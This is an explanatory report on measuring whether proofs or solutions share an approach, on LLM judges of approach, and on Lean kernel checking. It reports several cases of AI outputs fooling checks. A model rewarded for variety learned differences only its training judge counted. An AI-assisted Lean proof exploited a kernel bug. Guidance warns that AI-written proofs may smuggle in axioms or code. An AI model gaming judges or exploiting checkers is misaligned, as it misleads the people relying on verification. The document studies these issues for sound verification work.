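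Terence Tao replied to Gowers with several ways to compare proofs, including a conceptual one. In a thread that Roberts (2011) started on the nForum, a discussion site for category theorists, the philosopher David Corfield preferred the conceptual comparison to comparing formal texts. Another participant objected that Tao's idea seemed to rely on the outline of a proof, while the hardest part is often in the details. For decades, mathematicians had tried without success to build a theory of "motives" in algebraic geometry by imitating an older theory from topology. Vladimir Voevodsky eventually succeeded with much the same outline and new technical tools, so calling his argument the same as the failed attempts would leave out what he had achieved.

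Readers also differ in what they consider a detail. A contributor to *Only one proof*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, remarks that differences between two arguments seem to matter less to people with more powerful intellects. The contributor's example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Its two best-known proofs both find a set of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them, but a smallest counterexample could contain none. Asked whether the proofs are essentially the same, the contributor answers "Yes and no". The second proof still adds evidence for the theorem because it used a different set of configurations and new computer calculations. An error in the first calculations would probably not recur, though a flaw in the shared strategy would affect both proofs.

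### Five proofs that there are infinitely many primes

If sameness comes in degrees, one can try to measure it. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tested 19 measures on five formal proofs that no finite list contains every prime:

- **Euclid's proof.** Multiply all the primes on the list, add 1, and take the smallest prime factor of the result. If that prime were on the list, it would divide both the product and the product plus 1, which is impossible.
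- **Euclid's proof, rewritten.** The argument is the same, but it first proves a lemma that every finite list misses a prime.
- **Euclid's proof in finer steps.** One step of the original becomes several smaller ones.
- **Goldbach's proof (1730).** No two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257, …, which have the form 2^(2^*i*) + 1, share a factor. Each therefore contributes a new prime, and eventually there are more primes than the list has room for.
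- **Furstenberg's proof (1955).** This proof uses topology. Call a set of integers open if each member belongs to an endless, evenly spaced sequence inside the set, such as …, −5, 1, 7, 13, …. A nonempty open set is then always infinite. The integers that are not multiples of any prime on a finite list form an open set. If the list were complete, that set would contain only 1 and −1, which is a contradiction.

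Nikolaou decided in advance that the rewritten proof should count as the same as Euclid's, Goldbach's as similar, and Furstenberg's as very different. The table gives each proof's similarity to Euclid's on six of the measures, where 1 means identical.

| What the measure compares | Euclid rewritten | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs as written | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wording of the informal proofs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
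| Formal proofs in normal form | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Results the proof depends on | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Branches of mathematics involved | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| The missing prime the proof finds | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The first measure counts the edits needed to turn one formal proof into the other. By that count, moving part of Euclid's argument into a lemma changes the proof as much as replacing the argument with a topological one. Comparing the informal wording barely helps. Comparing normal forms matches the rewritten proof to Euclid's, since both reduce to the same text, but it also places Furstenberg's topological proof slightly closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is.

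The measures that came closest to Nikolaou's expectations are based on what each proof depends on. Each proof gets a list of every result it uses, every result those results use, and so on. The similarity of two proofs is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Euclid's proof has 13 items, Goldbach's 17 and Furstenberg's 23. Euclid's list shares nine items with Goldbach's, which gives 9/21, or 0.43, and nine with Furstenberg's, which gives 9/27, or 0.33.

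Furstenberg's proof therefore has as much in common with Euclid's as Goldbach's does, and it scores lower only because it also contains more that Euclid's doesn't. Putting so few proofs in the right order is not a demanding test, and even a measure that compared only the lengths of the normal forms passed it.

### Euclid's prime in Furstenberg's proof

The last row of the table treats the proofs as computations. Each one refutes the claim that a finite list contains every prime, so Nikolaou could run it as a program that takes a list and returns a missing prime. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof multiplies them, adds 1 and returns 211, which is prime. Goldbach's proof tries 3, then 5, then 17, and returns 17.

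Given the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, Furstenberg's proof returns 211. Its topological argument produces an evenly spaced sequence that contains 1 and avoids all multiples of those primes. The spacing is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the next number after 1 is 211, which is also the number Euclid's proof gives. The two proofs returned the same prime for all 1,024 lists that can be made from the first ten primes. The mathematician Idris Mercer had already worked out by hand in 2009 that Furstenberg's proof is essentially Euclid's.

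But this match depends on which number the program takes from the sequence. Furstenberg's argument needs a large one but doesn't specify which, and Nikolaou's program took the first one after 1. When it took the second instead, the list 2, 3 gave 13 where Euclid's proof gives 7, and the two proofs no longer produced the same result for any list. Nikolaou considers the first number the natural choice, which is plausible, but a proof that leaves such choices open does not correspond to a single computation.

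### Three theorems in Lean

Nikolaou wrote both the small proof checker and the library of lemmas for this experiment. To see whether the results held elsewhere, he repeated it in Lean with Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. This test covered 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2 and the formula for the sum 1 + 2 + … + *n*.

The dependency measures did well again. The average overlap with the base proof of each theorem was 1.00 for rewritten versions, 0.66 for proofs that Nikolaou had classed as similar and 0.45 for those he had classed as dissimilar. The averages came out in this order for all three theorems. But Nikolaou assigned the classes himself, and no panel of mathematicians has yet rated the pairs. The averages also hide some odd results for individual proofs about primes:

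| Proof | Overlap with Euclid's | Relies on Mathlib's own version of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid, rewritten | 1.00 | No |
| Goldbach | 0.88 | No |
| Euclid, in finer steps | 0.71 | No |
| Furstenberg | 0.70 | No |
| Euclid, cited from Mathlib | 0.66 | Yes, directly |
| Euler and Erdős | 0.33 | Yes, indirectly |

Euclid's proof written in finer steps scores almost the same as Furstenberg's, because its extra steps use a different part of the library. The proof that cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument scores lower than both. Nikolaou concludes that the main unsolved problem is the level of detail. A good measure would treat citing a lemma and writing out its proof as equivalent, but this is not yet feasible throughout a library the size of Mathlib.

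The last row matters most for anyone who wants independent evidence. Euler and Erdős's proof shows that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … over all the primes grows without limit, which could not happen if there were finitely many. It looks nothing like Euclid's proof and has the lowest score in the table. But Mathlib's proof about the sum relies, through a chain of technical lemmas, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which Mathlib proves by Euclid's method. This is not circular, and it probably happened because the theorem was convenient to use, but if Euclid's argument were wrong, this proof would fail too. None of Nikolaou's measures detected this dependence. He found it by listing the library's equivalents of each theorem by hand, then searching each proof's dependencies for them.

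In the Lean test, no rewritten proof had the same normal form as its original, even though computers can now handle proofs of this size. This is some evidence against Došen's suspicion that only length stood in the way of the logicians' criteria. Lean users write proofs with tactics, commands that fill in steps automatically, and small changes in the commands produce quite different formal texts. Nikolaou simplified only the parts specific to each proof, not the library's results, so a more thorough simplification might have found matches. Even so, the criterion as he could apply it was too strict to recognise Euclid's proof in a slightly different form.

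### Why Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This rule, known as proof irrelevance, matches the first of Straßburger's trivial definitions. When Nikolaou used Lean's built-in equality check to compare 70 pairs of proofs, each pair proving the same theorem, every pair counted as equal.

Proof irrelevance is useful because a formal definition may require a proof as one of its inputs. For example, a function that returns the first item of a list might require a proof that the list isn't empty. Two people could supply different proofs for the same list, and proof irrelevance guarantees, without extra work, that both get the same first item. A kernel only has to check whether a statement has a proof, so it can discard the information that someone comparing approaches would need.

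### How many approaches are there?

Nikolaou proposes reporting how many different correct proofs a model finds in *k* attempts, alongside its coverage. But his own data show how much this count depends on the definition of "different". The table shows the results of applying five rules to the five proofs from his first experiment.

| Two proofs are the same if they … | Proofs that count as the same | Approaches |
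|---|---|---|
| are identical as written | None | 5 |
| have the same normal form | Euclid's and the rewritten version | 4 |
| differ by at most 0.3 in their dependencies | All three versions of Euclid's | 3 |
| find the same missing prime | All three versions of Euclid's, and Furstenberg's | 2 |
| prove the same theorem | All five | 1 |

With a cut-off on a scale, the number of groups also depends on which solution the comparison starts from, as it does with numerical tolerances in answer matching. Measured by dependencies, Euclid's proof differs from Goldbach's by 0.57 and from Furstenberg's by 0.67, while Goldbach's and Furstenberg's differ by 0.71. With a cut-off of 0.7, Euclid's proof counts as the same approach as each of the other two, but those two count as different approaches.

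Counts for proofs written by language models vary just as widely. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the original proofs. In three runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 4.6% of the proofs cited exactly the same definitions and earlier results as the standard English edition. An AI judge, whose verdicts experts partly checked, found that another 68% followed Euclid's path at a different level of detail. Opus therefore used Euclid's approach in about 5% or 73% of its proofs, depending on whether a different level of detail counts as a different approach.

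Li and colleagues also found that citations overlapped more between separate runs of Opus (0.68 on average) than between those runs and the human proofs (0.37). Repeated attempts may therefore not be independent evidence. But part of the overlap is stylistic. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% in the human proofs, and two proofs can cite the same definitions and still argue differently.

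How finely to distinguish between approaches depends on the purpose of the comparison. Wagner describes an argument by Thomas Bradwardine, a 14th-century philosopher, that matches infinitely many souls with only some of an infinite collection of bodies. It is almost the same as Hilbert's story of a hotel with infinitely many rooms, which can take another guest even when it is full. Hilbert used the story to illustrate how infinite sets behave, while Bradwardine used his argument to argue that infinite collections could not exist, because a part would then equal the whole. It might be reasonable for a mathematician to call these the same argument and for a historian to disagree.

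For this reason, Nikolaou recommends describing two proofs with a profile of several measures instead of a single number. Furstenberg's proof and Euclid's, for instance, find the same prime but use very different concepts. He adds that a profile is harder to exploit. If developers used one of the simpler measures to reward a model for producing different proofs, the model could learn to rename variables, split lemmas or take detours. A user who accepts a result only after the model has found three approaches could face the same problem.

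### Is a rough standard enough?

Mathematicians arguably manage well without an exact definition. Dawson says that it is usually easy to tell whether two informal proofs are essentially different, and counts them as different if they use different concepts or tactics. For example, we can see without a theory that Furstenberg's proof is not just a rewording of Euclid's. This is surely good enough for a textbook author choosing proofs that will interest students.

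Dawson accepts that the differences are often a matter of degree and that some cases are subjective. He asks, for example, whether a proof that the sum of 1/*p* over the primes grows without limit should also count as a proof that there are infinitely many primes. One well-known collection does count it, but puts a proof of another result that also implies there are infinitely many primes in a separate section.

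Disagreements can be more serious in research. Wagner recounts a dispute over Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono's 1996 proof of Arnold's conjecture in geometry. After other mathematicians questioned the proof in 2012, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim published a revised version. Fukaya considered the changes technicalities, while others thought them too substantial to dismiss. Both sides knew the mathematics well, so more expertise would not have settled whether the two versions were the same proof.

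A rough standard is least reliable for judging whether two proofs provide separate evidence, because people judge how different proofs are mostly by their concepts and methods. Euler and Erdős's proof is clearly different from Euclid's by that standard, but its version in Mathlib depends on Euclid's result. Two proofs can also look alike and still provide separate checks, as the two proofs of the four-colour theorem do to some extent.

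Readers can judge how far two solutions support each other without counting approaches, by checking whether the solutions share a step that might be wrong. All five of Nikolaou's proofs use the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Nobody doubts that fact, so sharing it hardly weakens the proofs as separate evidence, and it adds almost nothing to *s* in the formula at the start of this section. Sharing a new lemma that the model proved in half a page would weaken the evidence more, because the lemma might be wrong, even if the two solutions have nothing else in common.

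This question is narrower than whether two approaches are the same, and it often has a definite answer. In a formal library, a program can trace every dependency, although Nikolaou still had to decide by hand which library results amounted to the theorem itself. In ordinary written proofs, someone first has to find the claims each solution relies on, including unstated ones, and recognise when two differently worded lemmas make the same claim.

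## Can a model judge whether two solutions use the same approach?

Someone who runs a hundred attempts at a problem will not want to read them all to see which ones rely on the same claims. The obvious substitute for a reader is another call to a language model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested how well such a judge matches people on competition problems at school level. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they differed meaningfully in at least one of three ways:

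- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining a new function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

The researchers assembled 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they chose two pairs they thought used the same approach and two they thought used different approaches, and they dropped any problem without two of each. Two annotators then labelled each pair without seeing the researchers' opinions. All 17 annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field.

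The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). Two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs that the annotators had agreed on, and therefore only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. A second judge, built on Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85%, but it matched 57 of the agreed pairs and therefore 11 of the disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few to show which judge handles hard cases better, and the labels on those pairs are only the researchers' own view. The task was probably also easier than it would be in practice, because problems whose solutions were hard to sort were less likely to be selected.

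### Why wording is a poor guide

Comparing the texts directly would take less computation. Lee and colleagues tried two common measures. One counts the pairs of adjacent words that two solutions share. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. On both measures, a paraphrase of a solution often scored as more different from it than a solution that used a new method.

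One of the study's problems shows why. A triangle has sides *AB* = 9, *BC* = 12 and *AC* = 15, and the bisector of angle *C* meets *AB* at *D*. The task is to find *CD*, which is 4√10. All six sample solutions begin by using the angle bisector theorem to find that *AD* = 5 and *DB* = 4. They differ only after this step, when some use different theorems. Most of the text is therefore the same whatever the approach, and the few lines that differ have little effect on the score. In the median problem, a word from one correct solution appeared, on average, in 61% of all the correct solutions. Both measures did worse on problems with more of this shared text.

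Conversely, solutions that use the same approach can look very different. Four of the six solutions use the same formula for the length of a bisector, but one of them restates the question first and uses bullet points under headings. When the researchers rewrote solutions with only small changes of wording or notation, such as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0 in place of *y* = *mx* + *b*, solutions with the same approach typically ended up further apart than solutions with different approaches.

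More elaborate measures, including one that splits solutions into steps before comparing them, had similar problems. They usually distinguished sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

Training a model to vary its wording does not give it more approaches. The researchers had the GPT-5.2 judge count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem, then averaged the counts. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the average fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after ordinary training on correct answers, and to 1.52 when the training also rewarded varied wording. About 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from solutions that shared the same approach.

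### What different approaches add to a vote

Varying the approach is useful. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave three models written plans for solving each problem and took a majority vote over the answers. The table compares votes in which all attempts followed one plan with votes in which the attempts were split evenly among four plans.

| Model | 16 attempts, one approach | 4 attempts, four approaches | 16 attempts, four approaches |
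|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 56.6% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 45.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 66.0% | 71.6% |

Four attempts using different approaches did about as well as sixteen using the same one, probably because a plan the model carries out badly can spoil all sixteen attempts in the first column but only a quarter of those in the last.

However, the researchers used an answer key to select the plans, which GPT-5.2 wrote, keeping only those that had led another model to the right answer at least once. When GPT-4o-mini devised its own plans, going from one plan to four raised the accuracy of the 16-attempt vote less, from 67.4% to 69.8%. These are also small or old models. The experiment measured the overall accuracy of the vote, but not how much more often an answer is right when different approaches agree on it, which someone with a single unsolved problem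 would need to know.

### Training a model to please the judge

If variety helps, a developer might want to reward it directly. Lee and colleagues did this when training Qwen2.5-3B. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a larger Qwen model, acting as judge, sorted the correct ones into groups by approach. Each correct solution received a bonus of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of solutions in its group. The total bonus for eight correct solutions would be 2.8 if they were all in one group, 4 if they formed two groups of four, and 8 if each used a different approach.

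The researchers then had two judges count the approaches among 16 correct solutions. The GPT-5.2 judge had played no part in the training.

| | GPT-5.2 judge | Qwen judge used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Trained on correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Trained on correctness and variety | 1.43 | 1.66 |

Variety fell by 18% from its starting level by the Qwen judge's count and by 38% by the GPT-5.2 judge's count. The 38% drop was larger than the drop without any reward for variety. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge would count.

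The bonus did not clearly succeed even by the Qwen judge's count. One of its three versions ended visibly above correctness-only training, at 1.79, one was about level at 1.71, and one was slightly below. Differences that small could be chance, since repeated runs of correctness-only training varied by about 0.09. The drop in the GPT-5.2 judge's count is too large to explain that way, and it occurred with all three versions. But the experiment covers one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

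### Four sets of instructions

A judge can only apply the definition of sameness in its instructions, and other studies from 2026 use different definitions. Each gives a working rule without attempting a general theory of when two proofs are identical.

In the study of Euclid's *Elements*, Li and colleagues asked the judge whether two proofs use the same key intermediate conclusions, meaning the facts each proof cannot do without. Drawing a line or placing a point does not count as one. By this rule, 7% of Claude Fable 5.1's proofs and 35% of GPT-6 Astra's used a different approach from the standard English edition.

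*Not All Proofs Are Equal* compares proofs by their "backbone", the main move that sets up the argument, and their "closing engine", the decisive step that finishes it. Two proofs count as the same approach if they share a backbone and work for the same essential reason. If the judge cannot identify something that one proof depends on and the other does not, it should group them together.

*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) compared proofs to find out whether its detector of AI-written mathematics relied on what a proof does or on how it is written. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the similarity of each pair of proofs from 1 to 10, with the instruction to "be generous". The paper treated proofs as equivalent if they scored 6 or more, although a 6 or 7 allows one key step to differ.

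These rules can disagree about a simple pair. Two of the triangle solutions find *AD* = 5 in the same way and then finish differently. One uses Stewart's theorem, which relates the sides of a triangle to a line drawn from one corner to the opposite side:

9(*CD*² + 5 × 4) = 15² × 4 + 12² × 5, so *CD*² = 160.

The other uses the law of cosines twice, first to find that cos *A* = 3/5 and then to find the length:

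*CD*² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5 = 160.

The last column of the table gives an interpretation of how each rule, as written, applies to this pair. The judges' verdicts might differ.

| Study | Two solutions are the same if they … | Stewart and cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | share tools, set-up and viewpoint; merge if unclear | Probably the same |
| Li and colleagues | pass through the same key conclusions | Depends on whether cos *A* = 3/5 is a key conclusion |
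| *Not All Proofs Are Equal* | share the backbone and the essential reason they work | Different, unless Stewart's theorem counts as routine |
| Huang and colleagues | score at least 6 out of 10 | The same |

A user who requires two approaches before accepting an answer would accept 4√10 under a rule that counts these two solutions as different, but keep sampling under a rule that counts them as the same. Neither rule measures how much the second solution adds. The two finishing steps are less separate than their names suggest, because Stewart's theorem follows from applying the law of cosines to the two halves of the triangle.

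### How the studies checked their judges

Only Lee and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with independent human labels on both kinds of pair. They found that, with a simple prompt, the judge too readily classed solutions as different approaches, for example because one included a final check. They added a list of differences to ignore and told the judge to class doubtful pairs as the same approach.

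In the Euclid study, two of the researchers reviewed a random 18 of the 371 proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 that the judge had classed as taking a different route from Euclid's. They confirmed all 18 but called four borderline. They did not sample the proofs classed as following Euclid's route, so the study does not show how often the judge missed a real difference.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* holds that several groupings of the same proofs can be valid, so it tests whether the judge is consistent. Under its instructions, the verdict on two proofs should not depend on which other proofs the judge sees. When the researchers gave the judge short summaries of smaller subsets of the same solutions, about 12% of pairs on average changed from the same group to different groups or the reverse. With the full texts, 18 to 21% of pairs changed.

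Summaries may be the wrong choice for verification, though. They make the grouping more consistent by leaving out detail, and that detail may include a false step that two solutions share.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the SnapJudge study's judge could tell flawed proofs from sound ones. That is a different skill from judging similarity, so the test does not show whether the judge's similarity scores are right.

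### Solutions that share a mistake

Most of these comparisons involve only solutions already judged correct. Lee and colleagues define approaches only for correct solutions, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* removes wrong ones before it measures variety. That suits a study of how varied a model's correct solutions are. But someone using variety as evidence of correctness does not yet know which solutions are correct, and the solutions could all be wrong for the same reason.

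For example, two of the six solutions to the triangle problem wrongly place the right angle at *A*. It is at *B*, opposite the longest side, because 9² + 12² = 15². Both solutions still reach 4√10 and were counted as correct, because they never use the false claim.

Suppose two other attempts did use it. One applies Pythagoras's theorem to triangle *ACD* and gets *CD*² = 15² + 5² = 250. The other places *A* at the origin, *C* at (15, 0) and *D* at (0, 5), and also gets 250 for the squared distance from *C* to *D*. Both attempts therefore answer 5√10, which is wrong. Lee and colleagues list coordinates versus classical geometry as a difference of approach, so a judge could follow the definition perfectly and report that two different approaches agree.

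To catch this, the judge would have to notice that both solutions assume a right angle at *A*, whichever approach each one uses.

The instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* group wrong proofs by the method the writer intended. For verification, one would want to group them by the error that makes them fail. Under these instructions, two proofs that use different methods but rely on the same false lemma would be separated, while two that attempt the same method but fail through unrelated slips would be grouped together.

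Wrong solutions can also make a model look more varied. When the researchers included them, the variety rating of Step-3.5-Flash, one of the less accurate models, rose by 203 points on a chess-style scale and became the highest of the 13 models. Part of that rise may come simply from counting more solutions, since a small number of correct solutions leaves little room for variety.

In the Euclid study, the judge initially classed 11 of Opus's proofs as valid arguments by a different route. A separate check of the geometry found that they contained contradictions about where points or lines lay, and the experts confirmed the errors. These were only about 3% of the proofs first classed that way, but they show that a judge can misclassify a flawed proof as a valid different approach.

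Even valid proofs by different routes can depend on much of the same material. To prove Proposition 5.18, about proportions, Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof works from the definition of proportion. The two proofs share no citations. But across all Opus proofs classed as different routes, an average of 47% of the results that only the AI cited were ones Euclid's proof already depended on indirectly. This overlap hardly matters in the *Elements*, because nobody doubts the early propositions.

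### A regress

The difficulty can be put as an argument against using variety of approach in self-verification:

1. Agreement between attempts is stronger evidence if their approaches would have to go wrong separately.
2. To claim that extra strength, someone must decide whether the approaches really are separate in this sense.
3. If the model that wrote the solutions decides, it may overlook a shared mistake for the same reason that it made the mistake.
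4. Asking the model to check its decision calls for another decision by the same model, which is open to the same doubt.
5. If a person, a program or a model with different weaknesses decides, the verdict comes from an external judge.
6. A model therefore cannot, without outside help, establish that its agreement with itself is independent evidence.

Assigning a different approach to each attempt in advance, as in the voting experiment, does not remove the second step, because someone still has to check that the attempts followed their instructions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* tested a judge on 100 correct solutions that were supposed to use a particular technique. The judge got the technique's role wrong in nine of them, where the technique had been a dead end or only a minor step.

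The third step is the weakest because it establishes only that the model may overlook the mistake. A model that wrongly puts a right angle at *A* in one attempt may well notice the error when it compares two solutions. The argument therefore shows that the reliability of a model's own comparison has to be measured from outside, not that the comparison is worthless.

**Judging whether two solutions use the same approach may be easier than judging whether they are correct.** A reader can often see that one solution uses coordinates and another does not without checking whether either is right. Lee and colleagues' annotators were not specialists, and their GPT-5.2 judge did about as well with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. If so, a model might compare approaches reliably even where it cannot judge correctness.

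But whether two solutions use the same method is the easier question, and the triangle example shows that a model can answer it correctly and still miss a mistake that both solutions share. It is harder to judge whether they rely on the same doubtful claim. A model can easily list the claims that both solutions state, without having to determine which are true, and a person could then check that short list instead of two whole proofs. Claims that both solutions assume but neither states are much harder to list, particularly for a model that also assumes them.

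The reply therefore best supports using models to shorten a person's work. It offers little support for removing people entirely, because someone still has to judge the claims on the list.

**A different judge model may suffice.** The GPT-5.2 and Claude judges scored equally well against the human labels, and Lee and colleagues' main findings held under both. For the model trained only on correct answers, the judges' counts were almost identical, at 1.786 and 1.791 approaches. But for the model rewarded for varied wording, variety fell by 34% by GPT-5.2's count and 18% by Claude's.

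Anyone who gives this reply accepts the fifth step of the argument and proposes a cheap external judge. Models from different developers share many mistakes, so we have to measure how independent the judge is, which requires questions with known answers.

**Once people have validated a judge, they don't need to check each of its judgements.** Lee and colleagues collected human labels on 80 pairs of solutions, then used their judge on thousands of solutions. Sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems cost about $7. This is the best of the three replies because it stops the regress with human judgement that people only have to supply once.

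The judge's two misses on 64 clear pairs are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, even if the pairs are treated as independent, and the disputed pairs were much harder. The labels cover only correct solutions to school-level problems, so they are weak evidence of how well the judge would handle research proofs and no evidence of whether it can spot a shared error. Testing for shared errors would require pairs of wrong solutions, labelled by people who know whether both fail for the same reason.

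A judge's validation can also go out of date, because a model trained or selected to satisfy the judge will start to produce the cases that the judge gets wrong. In the Qwen experiment, the two judges' counts differed by about 12% before training, and within the first few steps the judge with the higher count became the one with the lower count. Anyone relying on a validated judge would need fresh human labels after each change to the model that writes the solutions.

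## Can formal proof checking and tests take the judge's place?

In mathematics, a program can already judge a proof without relying on a model's beliefs. A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms, so the program can check it without knowing the subject. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) recalls that people used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

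### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if *p* then *q*", for example, is a function that takes a proof of *p* and returns a proof of *q*. If *f* is such a function and *h* is a proof of *p*, then *f*(*h*) is a proof of *q*. The kernel checks a finished proof in three steps:

1. It reads the proof as one large expression, built from functions, axioms and theorems that it has already accepted.
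2. It works out the type of every part. For *f*(*h*), it confirms that *f* expects a proof of *p* and that *h* is one.
3. It compares the type of the whole expression with the theorem's statement, and accepts the proof only if they match.

If a proof applies a theorem without establishing one of its conditions, a function is missing an input and the proof fails the check. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how convincing it looks. People also don't have to rely on a single checking program. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes writing another checker as well within reach of amateurs.

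One accepted proof is therefore stronger evidence than any number of agreeing attempts. If a model proves a hard theorem in 1% of its attempts, five hundred attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one valid proof, and the kernel will identify it no matter how many others fail.

When a proof is formally checked, its approach no longer matters for correctness. Ten written proofs that share a doubtful lemma are no more reliable than the lemma, but a formal proof has to include a proof of it. A second formal proof by a different approach may be worth having for its ideas, but the kernel checks both by the same rules.

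A kernel cannot show whether a statement is true if nobody has proved it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A system that failed may have had no argument, or may have had one that it could not formalise.

### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

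The false proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written in a different language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cites this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. But nanoda had failed because of an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week before the report on Lean's kernel. An up-to-date copy would apparently have rejected the proof. Checkers, like models, give less protection when they share a source. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the design.

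Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude models wrote it under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the guarantee assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the official kernel checked the guarantee's proof, which is slightly circular. A compiler bug could also invalidate the result, so the developers made a second version in another language.

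A submitted proof may also be written to avoid the kernel's checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, add a convenient axiom, or redefine a term in the theorem. To guard against this, the user can write the statement in a trusted file and use a tool called Comparator, which builds the submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

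### What the kernel leaves to be judged

None of these programs can tell whether the trusted file contains the right statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof. For example, any theorem about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because no such numbers exist.

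Even careful human work can prove a statement that differs from the intended one. The Kepler proof bounds the density of any packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. Kallel and El Louadi cite an observation that *c* can depend on the packing in the proof, while the intended statement needs one constant for all packings, and they use this as an example of two quantifiers in the wrong order. Both versions imply that no packing exceeds π/√18 in the limit, but only the intended one gives the same error bound *c*/*r* for every packing.

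Sometimes the formal theorem covers only part of a paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI papers from October with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved more. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a release dated 4 December. Lean accepted a proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but the accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

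The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but the Lean proof gives no assurance that the reasoning in the written proof, which is what most mathematicians will read, is sound.

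### The August results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB. A person who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs therefore has to read only the statements, which are about 1/380 the size of the proofs.

That part is harder than its length suggests. The twelve statement files contain 218 definitions written specially for them, and a reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term. Three of the results show how much the burden varies:

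| Result | Size of statement file | Special definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a non-sofic group | 1,117 bytes | 3 |
| Counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 7,483 bytes | 22 |
| Hardness of the closest vector problem | 10,839 bytes | 40 |

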